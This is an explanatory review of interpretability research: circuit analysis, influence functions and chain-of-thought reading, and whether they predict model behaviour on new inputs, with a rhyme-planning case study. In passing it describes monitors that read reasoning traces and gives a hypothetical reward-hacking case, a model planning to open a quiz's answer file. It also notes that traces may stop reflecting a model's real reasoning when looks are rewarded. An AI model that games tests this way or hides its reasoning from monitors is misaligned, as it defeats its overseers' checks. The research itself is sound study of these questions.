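# Track record of circuits, influence functions and reasoning traces in predicting generalisation

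## Circuits, influence functions and reasoning traces: what each one shows

Circuit analysis, influence functions and the reading of reasoning traces are ways of explaining why a neural network produced a given output. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They repeatedly give the network examples, measure how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the gap. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude learns in this way to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training rewards the right output but does not specify how the network should produce it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model learns are encoded in the billions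 of computations it performs for every word it writes, and its developers do not understand most of these strategies.

That ignorance matters most for inputs nobody has tried yet. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data, and good performance on the training data is not enough to predict it.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a toy task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained small networks to read a string of up to 40 brackets and answer true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, like `(()())`, with each closing bracket matching an earlier opening one. Every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `(())))`.

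A network can get all of this training data right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets and answering true whenever the two totals match. The data cannot favour either rule, because both give the same answer on every example. They give different answers for `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule gives true, but its third character closes a bracket that was never opened, so the nesting rule gives false.

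New test strings can't distinguish a counting network from a nesting network if they come from the same mix as the training strings. Both networks would get full marks on a million of them. The difference shows only on strings with equal totals and bad nesting. Researchers call this a distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the inputs a model was trained or studied on and those it now receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, makes the same point about large models. Two models can give identical answers while one uses a sound method and the other a brittle shortcut, and ordinary testing will not separate them until the shortcut fails.

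In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have stored the ending from a nearly identical sentence in training. Both methods give the same answer here, but a stored ending would not help if Dallas were replaced with a town that seldom appears in such sentences, such as Lubbock.

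Someone with a good explanation of the Dallas answer might therefore be able to predict the Lubbock answer. The three methods start from different material and would support different predictions.

| Method | What researchers need | What they get back | What it could tell them about new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | The model's weights and its internal activity on a prompt | A map of the internal parts behind the answer | What happens if someone alters one of those parts; how the model answers prompts that use the same parts |
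| Influence functions | The weights, a prompt with its answer, and a pool of training texts | A ranking of the texts by estimated effect on the answer | How the model would behave after different training |
| Trace reading | The text the model writes before it answers or acts | Written steps, plans and intentions | What the model does next; how it answers related questions |

### Circuits: the computation inside the model

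When a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. Some layers move information between tokens, and others transform it in place. Anyone with access to the weights can record all these numbers, but interpreting them is harder because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a single unit inside the model, or a fixed pattern across many units (a "direction"), that is active when a recognisable concept is present. To name a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is strongly active and look for what they share. If the passages are all about Houston, the Alamo and cattle ranches near Amarillo, "Texas" is a reasonable label.

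A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Some researchers use a collection of examples to look for the circuit behind a whole task, while others look for the circuit behind one answer to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues took the second approach, using a more readable stand-in for parts of the model to compute attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that led to a single output. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to push the output towards Austin. The graph also shows a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model used both reasoning and recall.

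The stand-in only approximates the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervention. They turn an internal part off, turn it up or set it to another value, and see what changes. For the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

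Such a map is most directly useful for forecasting the results of further interventions. If a researcher puts in the features for Georgia, the model should answer Atlanta. Forecasting what the model will do without intervention is harder. If the word Lubbock also activates the Texas features, the model should answer Austin. If it activates the Oklahoma features by mistake, the model should answer Oklahoma City, and a researcher who could predict that error would have good evidence of understanding something about the model. Both forecasts assume that the new prompt uses the same circuit, which a graph drawn for one prompt cannot establish.

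The graph is also incomplete for the prompt it covers. Lindsey and colleagues treated the model's attention patterns as fixed. These patterns determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, so the graph doesn't explain why information moved where it did. Whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The researchers then pruned the weaker connections to make the graph readable, and grouped related features by hand.

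A circuit also contains no reference to the training data. A researcher could know the Dallas circuit in full detail without knowing which documents produced it, or whether a model trained on different documents would have formed the same circuit.

### Influence functions: the training data behind an answer

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were added, removed or reweighted. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and researchers brought it into deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The paper contrasts influence functions, which start from the behaviour of the whole model, with circuit analysis, which builds up from small parts and has trouble explaining the complicated behaviour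 of large models.

Influence functions start from the finished model and estimate how slightly more emphasis on a training document would have shifted the model's weights, and how that shift would change its answer. Training the model twice, once with the document and once without, would measure the document's effect more directly, but repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much compute for a large model.

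Influence functions estimate how much each training passage raised or lowered the likelihood of a model's answer, and researchers rank the passages by that score. They learn more by comparing several rankings. For example, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the rankings for factual questions with those for reasoning questions to find out whether a model draws on the same kind of document for both.

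Suppose someone used influence functions on the Dallas answer. If a quiz page with almost the same sentence ranked highest, that would suggest the model had memorised the ending. If a Texas road atlas and a page about the state legislature ranked highest, the model more likely combined separate facts. Pages about the capitals of Ohio and Nevada might also score well, which would suggest a general way of handling any question of this form. A page that wrongly calls Houston the capital of Texas would probably rank near the bottom, with a negative score.

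An influence ranking most naturally supports the prediction that the model would become less likely to answer Austin if it were trained again without the atlas and the page on the legislature. Using the ranking to predict answers to new questions, such as one about Lubbock, takes a further guess, because the calculation doesn't cover them. For example, if near-copies of the question dominate the ranking, we would expect the model to make more mistakes about towns that have no near-copies.

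Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the real effect of changing the training data. The functions estimate the effect of small changes around the finished model, so the researchers expect them to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

The analysis also covers only pretrained models, which have learned from a large general body of text, whereas the assistants people use are trained further on human preferences. It includes only some of the weights. The search covered only a fraction of the training text, so it may have missed the most influential passage.

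An influence ranking also doesn't show how the model produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues observe that methods of this kind attribute a behaviour entirely to the training data and leave out the model's internal computation. Grosse and colleagues can divide an influence score among the network's layers, which shows roughly where a training passage had its effect but not what those layers compute.

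### Reasoning traces: the text a model writes as it works

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Reading one requires neither the weights nor the training data. Developers now train many models to write at length before answering or acting, even on easy questions. One trace in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) begins "Okay, so I need to figure out the capital of Greece." The model then mentions Athens, raises Thessaloniki as a possible alternative, goes back and forth, and answers Thessaloniki. The trace shows that the model considered Athens, whereas a reader who saw only the final answer might conclude that it had never learned the correct one.

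Models working on long tasks produce far more text than people can read, so developers may use a monitor, which is a second model or program that reads a model's reasoning, actions or both and flags misconduct. A model that is only confused about Greece gives the monitor nothing to flag. But if the same question appears in a graded quiz and the model can open the answer file, its trace might contain a plan to do so. That would be a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's test without doing what the task was meant to require. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can respond to a flag by blocking the action, substituting a safer one or looking into the case more closely.

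Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reflect its computation, though the connection isn't obvious. The stronger reason is that some reasoning has to be written down. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information travels from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. The weaker reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

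Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question without written working, and the Texas step took place inside the model. If the model had first written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", that sentence would have been true and might have matched the circuit. But a reader could not have told from the text alone whether the two-step route or the shortcut produced the answer.

A reasoning trace most readily supports predictions about the same run. A model that has just written a plan to open the answer file will probably open it. A bolder use is to treat the written reasoning as a rule and predict answers to new questions. For example, if a model writes that it picks a state's largest city as the capital, it should answer Boston for Massachusetts, which is right, and Chicago for Illinois, which is wrong. Such predictions are easy to check, and they fail if the model isn't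 using the rule it wrote.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two properties that a useful trace needs. Legibility is roughly whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains the reasoning that produced the answer. A legible trace can still leave out reasoning that mattered, so Korbak and colleagues do not count a harmless-looking trace as strong evidence that a model is safe, at least on tasks the model could do without writing anything down. They add that if developers reward a model for traces that look good, the text may come to reflect the reward more than the computation.

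Traces also don't show where the reasoning came from. The trace about Greece doesn't identify which training documents led the model to consider Thessaloniki, or what further training would stop it from doing so.

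## When an explanation counts as a prediction

Each of these methods usually starts from something a model has already done and produces an explanation of it, which may be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the computations inside neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain that the field has often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They write that the way to validate a hypothesis is to ask whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour.

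In machine learning, "prediction" means whatever a model outputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the scientific meaning, a testable expectation about what should happen under stated conditions. This section uses the scientific meaning, in which researchers make a prediction about the model and test it against the model's behaviour.

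### Kinds of claim, with a hard case for each

A **post-hoc account** is an explanation fitted to behaviour already observed, whose other predictions nobody has tested. Suppose a researcher studies the Dallas prompt, decides that the Texas features carry the answer, and minutes later swaps in California features, expecting "Sacramento". This explanation is more than a post-hoc account, despite the short gap, because the researcher committed to "Sacramento" before knowing the result. If the researcher had tried the swap first and come up with the explanation after seeing "Sacramento", it would be post-hoc, even if the published paper reversed the order. Testing only one prompt, chosen by the researcher, limits how widely the result applies, but it doesn't make the explanation post-hoc.

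An **intervention prediction** is a claim, made before the test, about what changing a given internal part will do. Researchers choose which layer to alter and how strongly. Someone who tries ten strengths until "Sacramento" appears has shown only that some strength works, which is much easier than correctly predicting the result for one strength. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, addresses this by fixing the settings first. For each model, the researchers recorded the layers to test, the procedure for making the change, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any result on the held-out data (examples set aside for the test). They tested each prediction once and reported the misses.

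An **input prediction** is a claim, made before the test, about how an unaltered model will respond to inputs not used to form the claim. A researcher might run the Lubbock prompt, see the Texas features active in the middle layers and forecast "Austin" before the model answers. That forecast isn't an input prediction, because it relies on the model's activity on that same prompt. To qualify, the researcher would have to forecast the Lubbock answer from what the model did on other prompts.

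A **training prediction** is a claim, made before the test, about how a model will behave after given training or a change in its training data. The training itself may already have happened. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, trained extra models from three new random starting points and has never evaluated, inspected or plotted them, keeping them for predictions it has already registered. The weights are fixed, but nobody knows how the models behave, so a claim about their behaviour is still a training prediction. Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, defends the general rule that whether a claim is a prediction depends on what the predictor knows, not on when the event happened. By the same rule, an influence ranking remains a post-hoc account until someone changes the training data, or finds a model trained on different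 data, and checks how the resulting model behaves.

**Detection** means flagging misconduct in a run by reading the record of that same run. If a monitor reads a model's plan to open the answer file and raises a flag before the model opens it, that is still detection, because the model had already written the plan in that run. If the developer concludes that the model will also open answer files in next week's quizzes, that is an input prediction, and testing it requires other quizzes. Sharkey and colleagues consider advance prediction harder and more desirable than monitoring.

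### Why a test has to be able to fail

The philosopher Karl Popper distrusted theories that could explain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he thought that the followers of Marx and Freud could stretch their theories to fit any event after the fact, whereas Einstein's relativity implied specific observations that might have gone against it. Another philosopher, Ronald Giere, argued that facts used to build a hypothesis are no evidence for it, because they never had a chance of refuting it. Applied to an explanation of a model, the argument runs as follows:

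1. A result supports an explanation only if the result was more likely with the explanation true than with it false.
2. If a false explanation would have passed a test as easily as a true one, passing was equally likely either way.
3. An explanation fitted to a result will agree with that result whether or not the explanation is true.
4. So agreement with the fitted result gives no support. Support has to come from a test that a false explanation could have failed.

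The first two premises follow from ordinary probability. Suppose 1,000 circuit explanations each have a prior probability (the probability before any test) of 0.3, and true ones pass their test 90% of the time. Then 300 are true, and 270 of those pass. If false explanations pass 60% of the time, 420 of the 700 false ones also pass, so passing raises an explanation's probability only from 0.3 to 270/690, or 0.39. If false explanations pass 10% of the time, 70 of them pass, and the probability rises to 270/340, or 0.79.

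| How often a false story passes | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The true explanation does equally well in every row, so the strength of the evidence depends entirely on how well the false explanations do. Researchers can easily forget to check those.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a case where a false explanation could also have predicted the results. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal activity into English sentences, and its developers had used one to argue that a model believed it was being tested. They steered the model towards and away from this supposed belief and edited the prompts to look more realistic, and their measure moved as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld object that it would have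 moved the same way if the internal state only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting. They consider the Texas-to-California swap a better test, because a wrong explanation of the Texas features would probably have failed it.

The prior of 0.3 in the example is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real value. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, mentions that we also lack information about how often proposed theories are true in science in general. The prior matters a great deal, because if only one circuit story in 20 were true, passing the stricter test would raise a story's probability to just 0.32.

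### The objection that timing is irrelevant

The third premise is the weak one. Philosophers call fitting a theory to evidence already in hand "accommodation", and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it gives less support than prediction. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some other ground behind it, which provides the support that people credit to the timing. Colin Howson objected to Giere that a hypothesis has the same content whenever someone writes it down, so the date can't change whether a fact contradicts it. If the Texas features carry the answer, "Sacramento" fits the explanation equally well whether the researcher thought of the explanation before or after the swap.

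Some hypotheses fitted to data also deserve full confidence. In an example by Deborah Mayo, someone calculates a class's average test score. Because the claim is derived from the scores, it was bound to fit them, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. So the third premise doesn't hold in general.

However, there is a strong intuition that lying about whether the prediction or the evidence came first is cheating. *State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, describes a scientist who gathers her evidence, hides it, and then publicly "predicts" what she has already seen. If timing made no difference, she would have nothing to gain from the lie.

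Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer an explanation that respects both sides. Overfitting means matching a theory to a set of data so closely that it captures chance features as well as the underlying pattern. Suppose a researcher has a model's answers to 20 questions about state capitals, and a simple rule accounts for 18 of them. The researcher can account for all 20 by adding one exception for small towns and another for states beginning with M, which illustrates Hitchcock and Sober's remark that "Accommodation is easy" (quoted in Votsis, *Objectivity in Confirmation*). But the patched rule will probably do worse than the simple one on the next 20 questions.

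"Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" compares two imaginary scientists. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers on all the data. Penny's success gives no extra reason to believe her theory if Annie arrives at the same one, or if we can inspect both theories and score them for overfitting. One such score, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore has to make the data about 2.7 times as probable to be worth adding. When we can't calculate such a score, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

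Readers of circuit research usually can't tell how much flexibility the researchers had in fitting an explanation to known results. Researchers decide which connections to prune and which features to group, and there is no agreed way to count those decisions as parameters. A test on fresh prompts avoids this problem because the researchers make their choices before they see the results. Timing is therefore a clue to hidden flexibility, but *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, by the philosopher John Worrall, denies that the order of theory and evidence matters beyond such clues.

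Successful predictions can also be evidence about the method that produced them. Patrick Maher imagines two people who predict the hundredth flip of a coin. One has watched the first 99 flips and recites them, while the other correctly predicted all 99 in advance. We would trust the second person's next prediction far more, because the chance of guessing 99 flips by luck is one in 2 to the power of 99. Marc Lange adds that the difference nearly disappears if the flips alternate between heads and tails, since anyone could then continue the sequence. Similarly, a run of correct predictions from a method of reading circuits is a reason to trust its next one, unless the answers were easy to guess.

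### Reporting only the successes

A researcher uses the stricter test, which a false story passes 10% of the time, to try one story on ten prompts, and publishes only one prompt on which it passed. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine will raise the story's probability to 0.79. But if the prompts are independent, a false story has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, and a true story is almost certain to. Because the researcher chose which prompt to publish, the result shows only that at least one prompt worked. That raises the probability to about 0.40, roughly as much as a single pass on the test that false stories pass 60% of the time. If the researcher had reported one pass and nine failures, the probability would have fallen to practically zero.

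Selecting among hypotheses has a similar effect. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, and an investigator could pick them out afterwards and present each one as a finding.

Selection also distorts the track record of a whole method. Suppose researchers test 100 stories once each, with the same prior of 0.3 and the strict test. On average 34 pass, and 27 of those are true. If only the passes are published, each published story still has a 0.79 probability of being true, but readers would see 34 successes in 34 attempts instead of 34 in 100. We can't tell from published case studies how often a method works unless we know how the researchers chose them. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, presented cases where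 their method had worked rather than a random sample of prompts.

A few recent studies publish enough to avoid this. *Natural Ungrokking* lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable one as a pass or a failure. The list includes the failure of an early pilot's only prediction alongside the four passes from the main grid of training runs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers grade explanations of single neurons, lists analyses that weren't registered beforehand separately, so readers can give these exploratory results less weight, though they may still be right.

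### What a cheaper method would have predicted

Even an honest forecast, made in advance and fully reported, may not depend on the explanation. Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 questions about state capitals correctly. Someone who knows nothing about its circuits can score 95 by forecasting a correct answer every time. A researcher who studies the circuit for a month and also scores 95 has not improved on this baseline, which takes less work. To do better, the researcher has to predict some of the model's five errors. Predicting three of them with no false alarms would raise the score to 98, and those three forecasts would be the evidence that the explanation helped.

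Some philosophers include this comparison in their definition of a novel prediction. Alan Musgrave counts a theory's prediction as novel only if the best rival theory doesn't also make it. Sharkey and colleagues similarly call for fair comparisons with relevant baselines on tasks that researchers haven't cherry-picked. They say such evaluations are still uncommon, and that interpretability tools have not proved consistently useful in them.

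Another baseline applies the method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that tracked human emotions. The 2025 paper runs a similar test by feeding 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still identify the favourable reviews with some success. Without this baseline, someone who found the same accuracy in a trained model might have concluded that the model represents sentiment.

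The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the model and see whether the trained model does better. Twenty copies can be enough. If the trained model beats all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the conventional 5% threshold.

### Whether an explanation has to name the real cause

An explanation is causally faithful if the parts it names actually produce the behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation must be faithful or need only predict. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. Under this definition, successful predictions are one measure of understanding, provided they come from knowing the mechanism.

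Li and colleagues drop this assumption. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. Realism, the opposing view, holds that good theories describe what is really there. In their bracket networks, interventions showed that some of the attention patterns that indicated the nesting rule worked against it, but the patterns were still useful signs of the rule. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where studies can link red hair with tolerance of painkillers without first establishing how one leads to the other. In *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, Sober similarly argues that scientists often keep models they know to be false, partly because they aim for predictive accuracy.

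Realists reply that a long run of successful novel predictions would be a miracle if the theory behind them weren't at least roughly true. The history of science only partly supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics point to Ptolemy's astronomy, which made impressive predictions even though it put the earth at the centre. A more practical worry is that the data may change. Šekrst and Geld note that a label may predict when a feature is active only because it names something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger. Such a label fails on data where the two no longer occur together.

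But a causal test doesn't establish what a part represents either. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, but switching it off would remove the masculine form in both cases, so the intervention can't show whether the model is biased. Testing the model on sentences about female doctors could show this. An explanation can therefore pass every intervention without predicting how the model will respond to a new input. Li and colleagues' attention patterns are the reverse case, since they could predict the response to new inputs without causing it.

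People who agree on the standards still disagree about which methods meet them. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their ratings, no family meets all three standards and the analysis of attention patterns fails every one, but Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make their predictions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists but argues that realists face the same problem. Large networks often contain several pathways that could each produce a behaviour alone, so several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. A realist who wants the true one needs evidence that rules out the others. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model and scores it by its expected error:

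L(e) = E[D(the model's actual answer, the answer that explanation e gives)]

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E averages over a set of questions about the model. The researcher has to state whether those questions concern interventions, new inputs or both. The Texas story could have a low error on questions about swapping features and a high one on questions about Lubbock. Removing a behaviour requires the answers about interventions, while deciding whether to release the model unaltered requires the answers about new inputs.

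## Planning ahead in rhyming verse: predicted effects and tests in other models

In the study that contains the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with that word. This claim is a good test case because it started from an attribution graph for one couplet, it implies that certain interventions should change the line in particular ways, and other researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in more than 20 openly available models. How much their results show depends partly on how researchers make attribution graphs.

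### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a second network to imitate the model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform information in place. This network, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of features that each read the model's internal state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to copy the MLP outputs closely while keeping most features at zero on any given token, because a short list of active features is easier to read. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised error is about 22%, where zero would be a perfect copy.

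Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement on its own had the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, because errors at one layer affect the layers after it. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may differ.

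To study one prompt, the researchers repair the replacement model for that prompt only. They run the real model, measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add it back in as error nodes. They also copy the real model's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its activations, and keep both fixed. As Barez and colleagues point out, the repaired version can match the original's activations on that prompt exactly. But that doesn't make the explanation good, because a bad transcoder would also match, with larger error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the repaired version to an approximation of a curve that is accurate at one point and less accurate further away.

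Holding these parts fixed makes the arithmetic between features simple. The effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two features on this prompt. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. As an invented example, suppose a "rabbit" feature receives +3 from a feature for words rhyming with "it", +1 from a carrot feature and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input in the graph is 3.5, and most of that comes from the rhyme feature.

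Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning program removes the features and connections with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers merge similar features by hand. One prompt required the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "digital" in different forms and contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They also tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered every case.

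### Interventions that cannot fail

The last step is to change a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. Some of these comparisons can't contradict the graph. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers for the change and clamp the model's activity there at the altered values, which means nothing inside the range can respond to the change. If they suppress the Dallas features and then measure Texas features inside the range, the drop comes from the same arithmetic that produced the arrow in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of validation is trivial.

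Beyond the range, the real model determines what happens, and the graph can be wrong in two ways. Mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh the effect it shows, or a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

A change in the output can still be an easy test to pass. Ameisen and colleagues typically alter a whole group of features at once and check the direction of the effect, not its exact size. They also try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. One of their addition experiments shows that a more precise prediction can fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should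 have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

The same researchers also tested interventions in bulk. For pairs of features, they compared the influence shown in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the pairs in the right order. On average, the graphs also predicted which features would affect the output better than two simpler measures, a feature's activity and its direct connections alone, but they were unreliable about details. Predictions of the model's overall internal activity were reasonable one layer after the change but got much worse over later layers.

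### What one prompt's graph leaves out

Predicting the response to a new prompt is harder, because each graph covers only one prompt. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations repeated the method on small open models and described the graphs as "execution traces". For example, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds any other pair of numbers.

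Features may not carry over between prompts either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who found a "say during" feature on one prompt and expected to see it on the next would sometimes be wrong, even though the model wrote the same word both times.

Fixed attention is a more serious gap for poetry. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model can continue with "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed it. The graph for such a prompt shows "Sally" leading to "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, the matching of "Aunt". Rhyming is similar, because attention has to carry a sound from the end of one line to the end of the next. A graph can show this transfer but not why the model attended to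 the earlier sound.

### Rabbit, habit and green

The couplet prompt gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that could end with that word.

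Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning combining at the last word. Instead, the graph led back to the line-break token between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The failed expectation was about the model's internal workings rather than its behaviour, and its failure doesn't confirm that the model plans. At this stage, planning was a post-hoc explanation of one line of verse, though the failed expectation does suggest that the researchers weren't simply reading their own guess into the graph.

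When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the ending. If the model had been improvising, the suppression should not have removed "like a starving", because the rhyme would not yet have affected its choice of words. This test could easily have failed, so I would count the intervention prediction as confirmed for this couplet.

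The researchers also tested whether location mattered by intervening at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature from a different poem. Only the change at the line break affected the ending. Suppression elsewhere would probably have done little anyway, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. But the injected "green" feature could have worked at other tokens, and it didn't. This confirms a more specific prediction about interventions, since the graph had already singled out the line break.

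The researchers then took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which is 35 out of 50 if they tried each word once on every poem. Some of these lines ended with the injected word but did not rhyme. After an opening line about a bot named Claude, the "green" injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", a word with a similar meaning, instead of "rabbit" itself.

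This is the best evidence of the set, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't pick the poems for success and almost none of these lines would have ended in "green" by chance. It confirms a prediction about an intervention across many prompts. However, the researchers gave no expected rate in advance, so we can't say whether 70% was better or worse than the graph implied. The test also shows that the model will follow an inserted plan, but not how often it makes its own.

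The evidence is weaker on that point. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. This figure is an observation of the model's internals, not a prediction about its behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues made no input predictions about couplets, such as using the graphs of some poems to forecast how the model would complete others, and no training predictions, such as what kind of text a model must learn from before it plans rhymes. Neither kind of prediction has been tested for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

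### How the researchers chose their cases

The couplet appeared alongside other case studies, including a jailbreak, a misleading hint, hallucinated answers and one question in three languages. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure judges how informative the graphs were, so readers can't use it to work out what share of predictions came true. They call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample", and write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

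The researchers fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to run the interventions only after settling on a case. If they managed this, they would have dropped prompts with unreadable graphs but kept those whose interventions went badly, which is a milder kind of selection. But the paper mentions no preregistration, so readers have to trust the researchers' account of the order of events and have no list of planned tests to compare with the published ones.

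Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a closed model, so outsiders can't inspect its weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can independently reproduce the finding, and that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one model. They and several other groups studied open models instead.

### What other researchers counted as planning

Four later studies looked for planned rhymes in open models, and their headline results seem to conflict. They also used different definitions of planning.

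*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest conditions for planning. A feature has to point towards one particular later word. Suppressing it early must change the next word, change at least one of the words in between, and remove the later word from the output.

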